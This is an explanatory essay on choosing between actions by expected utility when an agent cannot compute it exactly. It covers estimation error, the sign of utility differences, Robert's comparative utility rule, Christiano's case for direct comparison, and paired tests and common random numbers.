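# Comparing actions by expected utility when the agent cannot compute it exactly

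## Expected utility and agents that cannot compute it

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent that is unsure what its actions will bring about should choose the one with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly buy a lottery ticket at a price a pauper should refuse, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, gave the theory firmer foundations with theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out these theorems.

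Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has too little time, memory or computing power to calculate expected utilities exactly. It has to choose using estimates, which contain errors.

### Utilities, probabilities and their sum

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to settle how much the agent values it. The number u(o) measures that value for outcome o. The number p(o given A) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. The expected utility of A is then

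EU(A) = sum, over all outcomes o, of p(o given A) × u(o)

and each product in the sum is a term. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "given A" in puzzles where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Nothing below turns on that dispute.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry while carrying one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees the second outcome, so its expected utility is 1 × 5 = 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

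The figures 10, 5 and 0 come from the walker's preferences among gambles. Carrying the umbrella gets 5, halfway between the other two, because the walker is indifferent between carrying it for certain and tossing a fair coin between the best outcome and a soaking. Frank Ramsey devised this method, von Neumann and Morgenstern later took it up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, and both scales represent the same preferences.

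Preferences therefore fix utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all the walker's utilities by 10 and subtract 50, they still represent the same preferences, but the expected utility of taking the umbrella is now 0 and that of leaving it is −10. Changing the zero point or unit never changes the order of the two actions, but a change that preserves only the ranking of the outcomes can. For example, utilities of 8, 4 and 2 in place of 10, 5 and 0 describe a person who minds rain less. For this person, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so they should leave it at home.

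If an analyst reports that a project has an expected utility of 5, the figure is informative only when compared with another action's expected utility on the same scale. When people say that a single project has "positive expected value", they are usually comparing it with doing nothing, which they assign a value of zero.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

The umbrella problem has three outcomes because its inventor left everything else out. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a robot with opinions about only fifty logically independent propositions, which he calls "an absurdly small number". Each proposition may be true or false, so there are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The robot would have to store a probability and a utility for each one, since in general these do not follow from the values for the other combinations.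 A computer that added a billion terms a second would need thirteen days to evaluate a single action, or some forty trillion years if there were a hundred propositions.

Consequences also come in chains. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each moment, there are 100^10 possible histories only ten moments long, and summing over them at the same billion terms a second would take about three thousand years. These chains do not end quickly. Schwarz points out that whether someone walks or runs to the shop for soap can affect who is conceived months later.

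Structure in the problem can shorten the calculation a great deal. Suppose the robot cares about only twenty of its fifty propositions, and the value of any combination of them is the sum of the values of its parts. Then forty numbers describe its utilities, instead of 2^20, or about a million. The robot also needs fewer probabilities if some propositions have no bearing on others, as the distance to the next charging station plausibly has no bearing on the temperature outside. These simplifications lose no accuracy if the assumptions behind them are true, but otherwise the agent gets an exact answer to a slightly different problem. Even with them, Schwarz notes, the calculation generally remains too long, so designers of artificial agents simplify further, for example by ignoring everything beyond the next few steps.

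Even a single term can be too hard to compute, because the agent may have to derive its probability from other things it believes. Computer scientists have studied this problem in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link each uncertain quantity to the ones that directly influence it. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of those influences. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins 2013) reviews the main results. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing a probability from such a network is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Cooper's proof encodes an arbitrary logical puzzle as a network in which a certain probability shows whether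 the puzzle has a solution.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating a probability within a fixed margin is also NP-hard. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* gives the margin as any absolute error below 0.5. This is a very weak requirement, because an agent that answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5. In the worst case, then, no fast method can be relied on to do better than always answering 0.5.

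These results concern the worst case and are easy to overinterpret. Exact methods run quickly on networks with few interconnections. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised approximation for networks without extreme probabilities, where no quantity is nearly determined by the ones that influence it. Huggins concludes that near-certainty causes the difficulty, because near-certain links let someone build a logical puzzle into a network. A bounded agent can therefore estimate many probabilities well, but it lacks a method that works for all of them and may not be able to tell which ones it can estimate well.

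### Standard and procedure

Schwarz stresses that expected utility theory specifies which act a rational agent chooses, not how the agent arrives at the choice. The theory therefore doesn't require the agent to calculate the expected utility of every available act, which would be impossible. Someone on the way to buy soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run, check a shoelace or hum the national anthem, and nobody can list the outcomes of all these acts, let alone sum over them.

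Moral philosophers drew the same distinction in defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Critics objected that nobody could apply the doctrine in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* traces the distinction back to Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, and compares it to golf. The laws of physics govern the ball's flight, but golfers plan their shots without calculating forces. The encyclopedia also gives a closer parallel from investment. Total return determines whether a stock was a good buy, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund rather than try to pick winners.

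An agent can meet the standard without calculating expected utilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer observed that a person can catch a flying ball without computing its trajectory, by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range. *Bounded Rationality*, another version of Schwarz's chapter, uses the example to show how a simple rule can reliably lead to the best choice. Habits and standing plans can also replace calculation. People usually brush their teeth without deliberating, and a musician who stopped to evaluate every possible next note would ruin the performance.

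Calculation is an action, and it takes time. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left, turn right, or park and work out which turn is better. Parking only delays the turn, so making the better turn immediately beats parking. But the driver doesn't know which turn is better, so a little thought may still be worth the delay. How much thought is worth the time it takes is a separate decision problem.

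Some philosophers object that the distinction leaves the standard with no use if agents should mostly ignore expected utility when they decide. The usual reply is that the standard can be used to choose between decision procedures. An agent, or someone advising it, can ask how often a rule of thumb leads to an act with lower expected utility than an available alternative, and how much lower. I find no better reply in the literature, and this one is enough for the present purpose.

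*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) recounts how Herbert Simon in 1955 replaced exhaustive maximisation with "satisficing", a search that stops once an option reaches an aspiration level, and in 1978 shifted attention from the quality of the outcome to the feasibility of the process. One can accept Simon's point about process and still use expected utility to measure how well a process does. Without some such measure, it is hard to say why one aspiration level is better than another.

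### What an estimate is an estimate of

Habit and rules of thumb fail when a decision is new and the stakes are high. The agent then has to estimate expected utility, and an estimate can only be wrong relative to some correct figure. *The Optimizer's Curse* defines that figure, an option's "true value", as the expected utility that an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power (Smith and Winkler 2006; passage reprinted in Ben-Haim 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A $50,000 consulting study yields an estimate of the true value, which might cost millions to calculate.

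Smith and Winkler mention a 1978 objection to the word "true", which is that the figure is subjective because it depends on what the decision maker knows. The figure is subjective, but this is an advantage for studying bounded agents. Estimation error is the estimate minus the value that an exact calculation from the agent's own probabilities and utilities would give. An agent with misleading evidence can therefore calculate perfectly, make no estimation error, and still get a bad outcome.

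"The agent's own probabilities" cannot, however, simply mean how confident the agent feels. Schwarz describes an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people accept, but few would be confident of it in time. With unlimited computation, the agent could work out what its evidence already implies, and its estimate falls short partly because it has not done so.

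The utility an action actually produces is also distinct from its expected utility. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, but the result will be either 0 or 10, and a dry walk would not show that 4 was too low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes. Philosophers dispute whether her act was morally wrong. It may still have been her best choice given the evidence she had, and the crash does not show that she miscalculated.

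Estimation errors have two components, bias and random error. Bias is the average estimate over many uses of a procedure, minus the exact value. Random error is the amount by which a particular estimate departs from that average. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive illustrates them with arrows shot at a target. Bias is like misaligned sights on the bow, which send every arrow to the right even if the archer's hand is steady. Random error is like an unsteady hand, which scatters the arrows around the bullseye.

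Suppose the walker cannot multiply, and estimates the value of leaving the umbrella by imagining ten afternoons, each with a 0.6 chance of rain, and averaging their utilities. If four of the ten are dry, the estimate is 4, which is the exact value. Three dry afternoons give 3 and six give 6. The estimates average 4 over many attempts, so the procedure is unbiased. If the walker finds sunshine easier to imagine and pictures a dry afternoon six times in ten, the estimates will centre on 6. Imagining a thousand afternoons would reduce the scatter but would not change the bias of 2.

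### The difference between two actions

An estimate of 6 for leaving the umbrella is a mistake that matters, because 6 is more than 5. An estimate of 3 is off by half as much and changes nothing. What the walker needs to get right is the comparison, and for two actions A and B a single number expresses it:

D = EU(A) − EU(B)

A is better when D is positive, and B is better when D is negative. If A is taking the umbrella, D is 5 − 4 = 1. Changing the zero point of the utility scale does not change D, and changing the unit only multiplies D by a positive number, so the sign of D does not depend on the choice of scale.

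Finding the sign of D is not always easier than finding the totals. Suppose A yields a utility of 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not, while B yields t for certain. D is then the probability of the event minus t. An agent that could always find the sign of D quickly could test whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the first result, and so on. Twenty such tests would locate the probability to within about one millionth. A quick method for finding signs would therefore give a quick method for estimating probabilities, and the results of Cooper, Dagum and Luby are evidence against any such method working in every case.

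Many choices are much easier than that. If A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, and better in some cases that might happen, the agent can tell that D is positive without calculating any expected utilities. Most decisions worth an estimate lie between these extremes. The agent can do part of the calculation, but that part is noisy or incomplete, and the sign of D depends on the whole. The question is how such an agent should use its limited effort so that its errors rarely make the worse action look better, and even more rarely when the difference is large.

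## The choice depends only on the sign of a difference

Two actions open to the same agent usually have a lot in common, and what they share doesn't affect which is better. This is easiest to see when we write D as one sum.

### One sum instead of two

The earlier formula for expected utility ran over outcomes. For comparisons it is more convenient to sum over states of the world. A state settles everything that the agent's choice does not influence, such as whether it rains, so each action has one definite result in each state. Let u(A, w) be the utility of doing A in state w. If the choice does not affect the probabilities of the states, both expected utilities use the same weights, and subtracting one from the other gives

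D = sum, over all states w, of p(w) × [u(A, w) − u(B, w)]

Taking the umbrella is better than leaving it by 5 in rain and worse by 5 in dry weather, so D is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, as before.

David Robert (2024), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, works through a choice between a 1% chance of a prize worth 1,500 and an independent 2% chance of a prize worth 700. There are four states, each specifying what would happen under each gamble. Only the first gamble would win in 0.98% of cases, only the second in 1.98%, and both in 0.02%. The first gamble's utility minus the second's is 1,500, −700 and 800 in these states, so D = 14.7 − 13.86 + 0.16 = 1. In the remaining 97.02% of cases neither gamble would win, which adds nothing to D. Describing states this way also handles most actions that seem to change the probabilities, because each state already includes what would happen under each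 action.

Anything that adds the same utility to both actions in a state drops out of the sum. Suppose the scenery is worth 100 to the walker on a dry afternoon and 40 on a wet one, with or without an umbrella. The two expected utilities rise from 5 and 4 to 69 and 68, and D is still 1. The walker does not need even a rough idea of what the scenery is worth. But a consequence that both actions share can add more utility to one than to the other. A flask of hot tea is worth more to a soaked walker than to a dry one, so the tea changes D.

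Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 that agents should prefer A to B whenever this sum of differences is positive. Robert notes that this rule agrees with expected utility theory whenever there are finitely many states and the choice does not affect their probabilities. The rule can also settle some cases with infinite totals. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss, so the expected prize is infinite. A second game that always pays one unit more also has an infinite expected prize, so comparing the totals gives no reason to prefer it. But the difference is 1 in every state, so D is 1 and the agent should prefer the second game under Colyvan's rule.

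### From two errors to one

An estimate of D obtained by subtracting one estimated total from the other has an error of its own:

error in D = error in A − error in B

If both totals are 5 too high, their difference D is exactly right. If one is 5 too high and the other 5 too low, D is off by 10.

Suppose the agent knows that each estimate is within e of the exact value. The error in D is then at most 2e, so an estimated gap of more than 2e guarantees the right choice. With a smaller gap, the agent may choose the worse action, but it loses at most 2e minus the gap. This is because, if it chooses A, A's exact value is at least A's estimate minus e, and B's is at most B's estimate plus e. For example, if e is 3, estimates of 20 for A and 12 for B guarantee that A is better. With estimates of 20 and 16, B could be better, but by at most 19 − 17 = 2. The argument works for any number of actions,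 since it applies to the chosen action and whichever one is really best.

The error in D reaches 2e only when both estimates are as wrong as they can be, in opposite directions. If an agent makes similar mistakes about both actions, the error in D will be much smaller than 2e, which is why some estimation methods are designed to create shared error.

### The chance and cost of a wrong sign

Agents seldom have guaranteed limits on their errors, but they may know roughly how much their estimates scatter. Suppose the two errors average zero and jointly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The error in D is then normal too, and its variance is

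s² = var(A) + var(B) − 2 × cov(A, B)

Here var(A) and var(B) are the average squared errors in the estimates for A and B. The covariance cov(A, B) is the average product of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to go in the same direction. The square root, s, is the standard deviation of the error in D, a measure of its typical size.

The agent gets the wrong sign when the error in D is opposite in direction to D and larger. The probability of this is

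chance of a wrong sign = Φ(−|D|/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Suppose the errors in A and B have standard deviations of 3 and 4, and D is 2. If the errors are independent, s is 5 and the agent chooses wrongly 34% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 0.9 × 3 × 4 = 10.8, s falls to 1.84, and the agent chooses wrongly 14% of the time. Neither total is any more accurate than before.

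A wrong choice costs |D|, so the expected loss is |D| × Φ(−|D|/s). The table gives values for gaps of different sizes.

| Gap between the actions, as a multiple of s | Chance of a wrong sign | Expected loss, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.004 |

The expected loss is largest when the gap between the actions is moderate. An agent choosing between nearly tied actions is wrong almost half the time but loses almost nothing, while a mistake when the gap is large would lose a lot but rarely happens. If x = |D|/s, the expected loss is sxΦ(−x), which peaks where Φ(−x) = xφ(x), with φ the standard normal density. The peak is at x of about 0.75, where the expected loss is about 0.17s.

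The walker who estimates the value of leaving the umbrella by imagining ten afternoons is close to this worst case. If the imagined weather has the right probabilities, s is about 1.55. D is 1, which is about 0.65 times s. The walker therefore chooses wrongly about a quarter of the time and loses about 0.26 on average.

These figures assume normally distributed errors, so extreme errors are very rare. If the agent knows only that the error in D has mean zero and standard deviation s, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a wrong sign to s²/(s² + D²). The expected loss is then at most s/2, about three times the peak for normal errors, and it may fall slowly as the gap grows. At a gap of 10s, it could still be about 0.1s, whereas for normal errors it is practically zero.

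Equal biases in the two estimates cancel, but reducing random error helps only if the bias that remains is too small to reverse the sign of D. The walker who finds sunshine easier to imagine overrates only one action, leaving the umbrella. That walker's estimates of leaving it centre on 6, so the estimates of D centre on −1 when the true figure is 1. The walker chooses wrongly about three times in four after imagining ten afternoons, and practically every time after imagining a thousand, because the scatter has almost gone.

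### How a better estimate can lead to a worse choice

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to the post *We Don't Have a Utility Function*, argued that maximising utility requires estimating the sign of the difference between two actions' expected utilities, and that estimating one action's utility more accurately can make the estimate of the sign less accurate. The commenter thought that "Pascal muggers" exploit this. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward. A victim who carefully works out how much that remote chance adds to the value of paying may never look for equally remote chances that favour refusing.

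The comment contains no proof, but a simple example supports it. Suppose a buyer compares two flats on the same street, the first worth 15 to the buyer and the second 13. Each value includes 5 for quiet nights, which the buyer has not thought about. The buyer therefore estimates 10 and 8, and correctly prefers the first flat. Then the seller of the second flat mentions the quiet nights. The buyer correctly raises the second estimate to 13 but leaves the first at 10, so the total error falls from 10 to 5, yet the buyer now buys the worse flat.

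The buyer could have avoided this by asking whether the first flat had the same advantage, without estimating how much the advantage was worth. A seller who chooses which advantages to mention relies on buyers not asking that question.

The variance formula shows when improving only one estimate does harm on average. If the agent learns A's exact value, s² changes from var(A) + var(B) − 2 × cov(A, B) to var(B), which is an increase whenever the covariance is more than half of var(A). For two equally noisy estimates, this means a correlation above one half. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a wrong sign was 14%. Learning only A's exact value raises it to 31%, and learning only B's raises it to 25%. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero, and reducing either error makes a wrong sign less likely. The forum argument against improving one estimate at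 a time therefore applies only when the two estimates share enough error.

### When the sign is enough

A firm deciding whether to send someone a special offer needs to know whether the offer raises the chance of a purchase by enough to cover its cost. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that good decisions of this kind do not require accurate or unbiased estimates of the effect. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) repeats one of their examples, in which treating a person is worthwhile if the effect is greater than 1%. Overestimating an effect that is already above 1% does not change the decision, and neither does underestimating one that is below it.

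Some firms estimate only how likely people are to buy after seeing an advertisement, not how likely they were to buy anyway, and show it to those with the highest estimates. *Causal Classification* examines when, if ever, this is preferable to estimating the advertisement's effect. The estimated effect is the difference between two predictions, and if their errors are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs. Leaving one prediction out removes noise but introduces bias. This can be worthwhile if the people most likely to buy are also those the advertisement influences most, but not if they would have bought the product anyway.

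Elliott and Lieli's *Predicting Binary Outcomes* proposes a statistical method for directly estimating the sign of the difference between a probability and a cutoff. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and judges that chance from the applicant's income. The bank's decisions depend only on the incomes at which the chance of repayment crosses 80%, so the paper suggests estimating those crossing points directly, rather than the chance of repayment at every income, as is usual. A suitable model is then easier to find, because a model can be wrong about the probability almost everywhere and still cross 80% in the right places.

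The drawback is that the crossing points depend on the bank's utilities. If defaults become more costly and the threshold moves to 90%, the bank has to find new crossing points, whereas a good estimate of the whole curve would still be usable. *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* allows a similar exception when it is unclear what the estimates will be used for. Fernández-Loría and Provost add that accurate effect estimates matter for evaluating decisions, particularly if someone questions how or why the firm made them. Estimating only the sign makes most sense for an agent that faces one known decision and will not have to justify it in detail.

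### Comparing each option with its best rival

With more than two options, an agent can compare the first two, keep the better one, compare that with the third, and so on. If it gets every sign right, it ends with the option that has the highest expected utility, and it can forget each option it discards. Robert defends a different rule, under which discarded options still matter.

He defines the comparative utility of an option in a state as its utility there minus the utility of the best alternative to it in that state. The probability-weighted sum over all states is the option's expected comparative utility, and agents should choose the option for which this is highest. (Robert's final measure compares these totals with one another once more, which does not change their order.) When there are only two options, A and B, their expected comparative utilities are D and −D, so the rule agrees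 with expected utility theory. With three it may not, as in this example, where a fair coin decides the state:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Expected comparative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| b | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | −3 |
| c | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Option a has the highest expected utility. On heads, it is ahead of its best rival, b, by 1, and on tails it is behind its best rival, c, by 5, for an average of −2. Option c is behind a by 6 on heads and ahead of both rivals by 5 on tails, for an average of −0.5. Robert's rule therefore favours c, which has the higher average.

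The disagreement comes from how far an option leads the runner-up in states where it is the best option. Call this lead its winning margin. Expected comparative utility equals expected utility plus the expected winning margin, minus an amount that is the same for every option. Leaving out that shared amount, the scores in the table are 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 for a, 4.5 for b, and 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 for c. Robert's rule therefore favors options that are far ahead of the rest in some state more than expected utility does.

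One of Robert's examples has the same pattern. Alice is going for a walk, and sun and rain are equally likely. An umbrella with rain boots has the highest expected utility, 6.5. The other four options all have 6, including a poncho with boots, which is best in rain, and running shoes with no protection, which are best in sun. Under Robert's rule, Alice would choose either of those two over the umbrella and boots.

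Robert accepts that expected utility is the right measure of what an agent should prefer, but he denies that it measures how much an option deserves to be chosen, which he calls its choiceworthiness. Suppose an agent can get 100 for certain. Robert holds that this option is more choiceworthy if the alternatives are worth −100 than if they are worth 99, because by passing it up the agent would miss out on 200 in the first case and only 1 in the second. To extend the idea to uncertain choices, he uses Gandalf's principle, which comes from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. Under this principle, an agent need only compare the options within each state, and can ignore how good or bad the state itself is.

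However, Gandalf's principle does not favour Robert's rule over expected utility, because the sum for D also uses only differences within states. So does a rule that measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each state, including itself, and Robert acknowledges that this rule always agrees with expected utility. His own rule differs by also counting an option's lead over the others when it is best. He argues that leaving out the lead is implausible, because an option certain to be best would then score zero however far ahead it was. But a large lead shows only that choosing another option would lose a lot of utility. When the agent knows the state, the size of the lead never changes which option is best, and it is hard to see why it should when the agent is unsure.

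Robert also argues that, over many independent repetitions of a choice, an agent that follows his rule will almost certainly accumulate the most comparative utility. He conjectures that in such sequences the rule always agrees with expected utility theory. The choice in the table is a counterexample. If it is repeated a thousand times, with a new coin toss each time, an agent that follows Robert's rule always chooses c and gets about 4,500 units of utility, whereas always choosing a yields about 5,000.

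The main objection to the rule is that options nobody should choose can change which option it favours. Remove b from the table, and a is ahead of c by 6 on heads and behind by 5 on tails. The expected comparative utility of a is then 0.5 and that of c is −0.5, so the rule now favours a, even though b was worse than a on heads and no better on tails. The philosopher Paul Bartha raised the objection with Robert using the example of an assassin who can use poison, with an expected utility of 8, or a dagger, with 9. Both theories favour the dagger. The assassin then finds a second, bulkier dagger, which is slightly worse than the first at one of three equally likely venues and equally good at the other two. The second dagger removes nearly all of the first one's winning margin, and Robert's rule now favours poison.

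Robert agrees that this is counterintuitive. He replies that it seems absurd only to someone asking which option to prefer, when the question is which is choiceworthy. That reply depends on his argument for the winning margin, which is the weakest part of his case. He also recognises that people could manipulate the rule by inventing alternatives, and suggests ignoring outcomes with very small probabilities. This would not help with the assassin's case, because the assassin really has a second dagger and a one-in-three chance of finding the target at each venue.

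A bounded agent has a further reason to avoid Robert's rule. It can compare a with c by expected utility without considering b. Under Robert's rule, it would have to know the best rival in every state, and overlooking or misjudging b could reverse the order of a and c.

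## Direct comparison and separate estimation

An agent that wants the sign of D can use separate estimation, where it estimates each action's expected utility and subtracts, or direct comparison, where it estimates the difference without first working out either total. The two methods always agree when the calculations are exact. Paul Christiano (2013) argued in the blog post *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* that they can disagree when the calculations are noisy, and that estimating every option's value and picking the highest is then not always the best way to choose.

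### Two guesses at one number

In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two projects, X and Y, that both do good by cutting carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much X would cut emissions and how much good each unit of reduction does, then multiplies the two figures. Bob does the same for Y. Their estimates are unbiased, they trust each other completely, and they choose the project with the higher product. But a unit of reduction does the same good whichever project achieves it, so X is better exactly when it cuts emissions more, and their estimates of a unit's value should not affect the choice.

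Suppose Alice and Bob both know that X saves 10 units and Y saves 8. The true value of a unit is 1, and each guess at it is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If they guess independently, the estimate of D is 10 times Alice's guess minus 8 times Bob's. It averages the correct value, 2, but its standard deviation is 0.3 × √(10² + 8²), or about 3.8, so it has the wrong sign about 30% of the time. If they agree on a single guess, the estimate of D is twice that guess, and it has the wrong sign only when the guess is below zero, about 0.04% of the time. The single guess is no more accurate than either of the two it replaces, but they choose correctly whenever it is positive, even if it is as far off as 0.4 or 1.8.

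Only the shared error disappears in this way. If Alice and Bob are also unsure how much each project saves, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit, they still choose wrongly about 8% of the time when they use a single guess at the value of a unit, and about 31% of the time when they use two.

Alice and Bob would do better if they ignored their guesses at the value of a unit and compared emissions alone than if they compared two careful, unbiased calculations. Christiano had often dismissed the advice to ignore an estimate whose error bars are too big, because a noisy estimate is better than none, but the advice works in this case. He adds that even a rule as crude as "do the cheapest thing" will sometimes predictably beat a comparison of independent estimates.

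### Is the example too easy?

If Alice and Bob had read each other's work, they would have noticed that both had estimated the value of a unit, and averaging their guesses would have made a wrong choice practically impossible. Christiano grants this but replies that real estimates seldom contain exactly the same intermediate figure. The natural analyses of a health project and an education project in a poor country might share no steps, though both depend on how that society will develop. Their errors are then related in a way that simple averaging can't correct. Christiano advises making the two analyses as similar as possible, even if this means leaving out information that would improve one of them on its own.

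Christiano doubts that even one careful analyst working alone would be consistent. When he estimates the same thing twice without remembering the first answer, he tends to get different results, and his separate estimates of A and B rarely add up to his estimate of A + B. A commenter pointed to an experiment published in 2008 by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, who asked people trivia questions and then asked the same people again weeks later. Averaging one person's two answers improved accuracy about a third as much as averaging the answers of two different people.

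The commenter concluded that about two thirds of the error peculiar to a person is stable and the rest is new each time. If the same proportions held for the value of a unit of emissions, and Alice evaluated both projects herself some weeks apart, her two guesses would have a correlation of about two thirds. She would choose wrongly about 19% of the time, compared with 30% if a different person evaluated each project and 0.04% if a single guess were used for both. The proportions surely differ between trivia and the value of a tonne of carbon, but Alice's choice would be safe only if nearly all of her error were stable.

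A third complaint is that the unknown value factors out of this example completely, which rarely happens. Christiano answers that it often factors out in part. An analyst comparing two health programmes doesn't need to know how much health matters, and may not need to know how much health either programme produces. The analyst can instead estimate how many times as many people one programme reaches and how many times as much it does for each. If X reaches 1.5 times as many people as Y and does 0.8 times as much for each, X produces 1.2 times as much health, whatever the totals are. Christiano would then concentrate on the most important comparisons and treat the programmes as equal on the rest. Treating them as equal saves effort, but it discards real differences and can cause a kind of inconsistency that never occurs with totals.

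### Why the method matters if the answer is the same

One reader of the post objected that the argument conflicts with a theorem. X has a higher expected value than Y if and only if X − Y has a positive expected value, so a sufficiently rational agent should get the same answer whether it estimates the two values separately or estimates their difference directly.

The theorem is true, but it concerns exact expected values. Ehrlichman and Henderson (2008), in *Comparing Two Systems Using Gaussian Copulae*, start from the same equivalence and then consider how to sample X and Y. Different ways of pairing the samples leave the expected difference unchanged but change the variance of the estimate, so two procedures can estimate the same quantity with very different accuracy.

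The objector had limited the claim to agents that are rational enough. The reply was that no computable agent, however rational, keeps all its beliefs consistent, since it would then have to be certain of every mathematical theorem. Someone asked for a simple case in which an agent's estimates of X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X don't add up to zero, although the exact differences must. Another reader wrote a short program in which X, Y and Z are all worth one half, but each time the program uses one of these values, it draws a new random estimate between 0 and 1. Computing the three differences takes six draws, and in the run the reader posted, the differences added up to −0.424. If the program had stored one estimate for each option and reused it, the sum would have been exactly zero, although the estimates would have been no more accurate.

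A defender of separate estimation can correctly object that Alice and Bob are bad Bayesians. A proper Bayesian would treat the value of a unit as one unknown quantity, update on both guesses, and rank the projects correctly from their totals. An unbounded agent therefore gains nothing from direct comparison. But the update takes a lot of computation. The agent has to find everything its two estimates have in common, including connections that run through several other beliefs, then revise both estimates, and then revise them again in light of those revisions. Christiano says that, in general, only a logically omniscient agent could be sure of having finished. A bounded agent can get much of the benefit by estimating the difference directly instead of estimating both totals. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which method such an agent should use, because that depends on the errors each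 method leaves and how much work it takes to remove them.

### Paired tests and common random numbers

Statisticians have long used the same idea in the paired test, which analyzes the differences within pairs of measurements. Suppose a coach wants to know which of two running shoes is faster, and the first is really faster by 1 minute on average. Runners' times over the course have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, mostly because some people run faster than others. If ten runners wear the first shoe and ten others wear the second, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2 minutes, and the slower shoe has the faster average about a third of the time. If the same ten people run in both shoes instead, the coach can calculate the difference for each runner and average the ten differences. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, their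 average has a standard deviation of about 0.63 minutes, and the slower shoe has the faster average only about 6% of the time. The coach still learns very little about how fast either shoe is in general, because ten runners are too few.

Simulation offers even tighter control, because a computer can repeat exactly the same circumstances. An analyst who wants to know whether a second server would shorten a queue can run both designs with the same stream of random numbers, so that the same customers arrive at the same moments and need the same amount of service. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) calls this method the simplest and probably the most widely used way of making simulated comparisons more efficient. Each design determines the variance of its own results, but the analyst can control the covariance between them, and a positive covariance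 reduces the variance of the difference.

The walker with the umbrella can do this too. If the scenery is again worth 100 on a dry afternoon and 40 on a wet one, the expected utility is 69 with the umbrella and 68 without it. Suppose the walker imagines ten afternoons with the umbrella and ten other afternoons without it, then compares the average utilities. Differences in weather between the two batches dominate the result, and the walker wrongly leaves the umbrella behind about 44% of the time. If the walker instead evaluates both actions on the same ten afternoons, the scenery cancels and the chance of error falls to about 27%. To estimate D equally precisely from separate batches, the walker would need about 850 afternoons for each action.

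### When pairing adds error

Trying both actions in the same circumstances helps only if those circumstances tend to push both results in the same direction. Suppose someone is choosing between an umbrella stall, which earns 10 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, and an ice-cream stall, which earns 9 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one. Rain has a probability of one half, so the umbrella stall earns 0.5 more a day on average. If both stalls are simulated on the same days, a run of dry weather lowers the umbrella stall's earnings and also raises the ice-cream stall's. After a hundred shared days, the ice-cream stall is ahead about 31% of the time, compared with about 23% when each stall is simulated on a separate hundred days.

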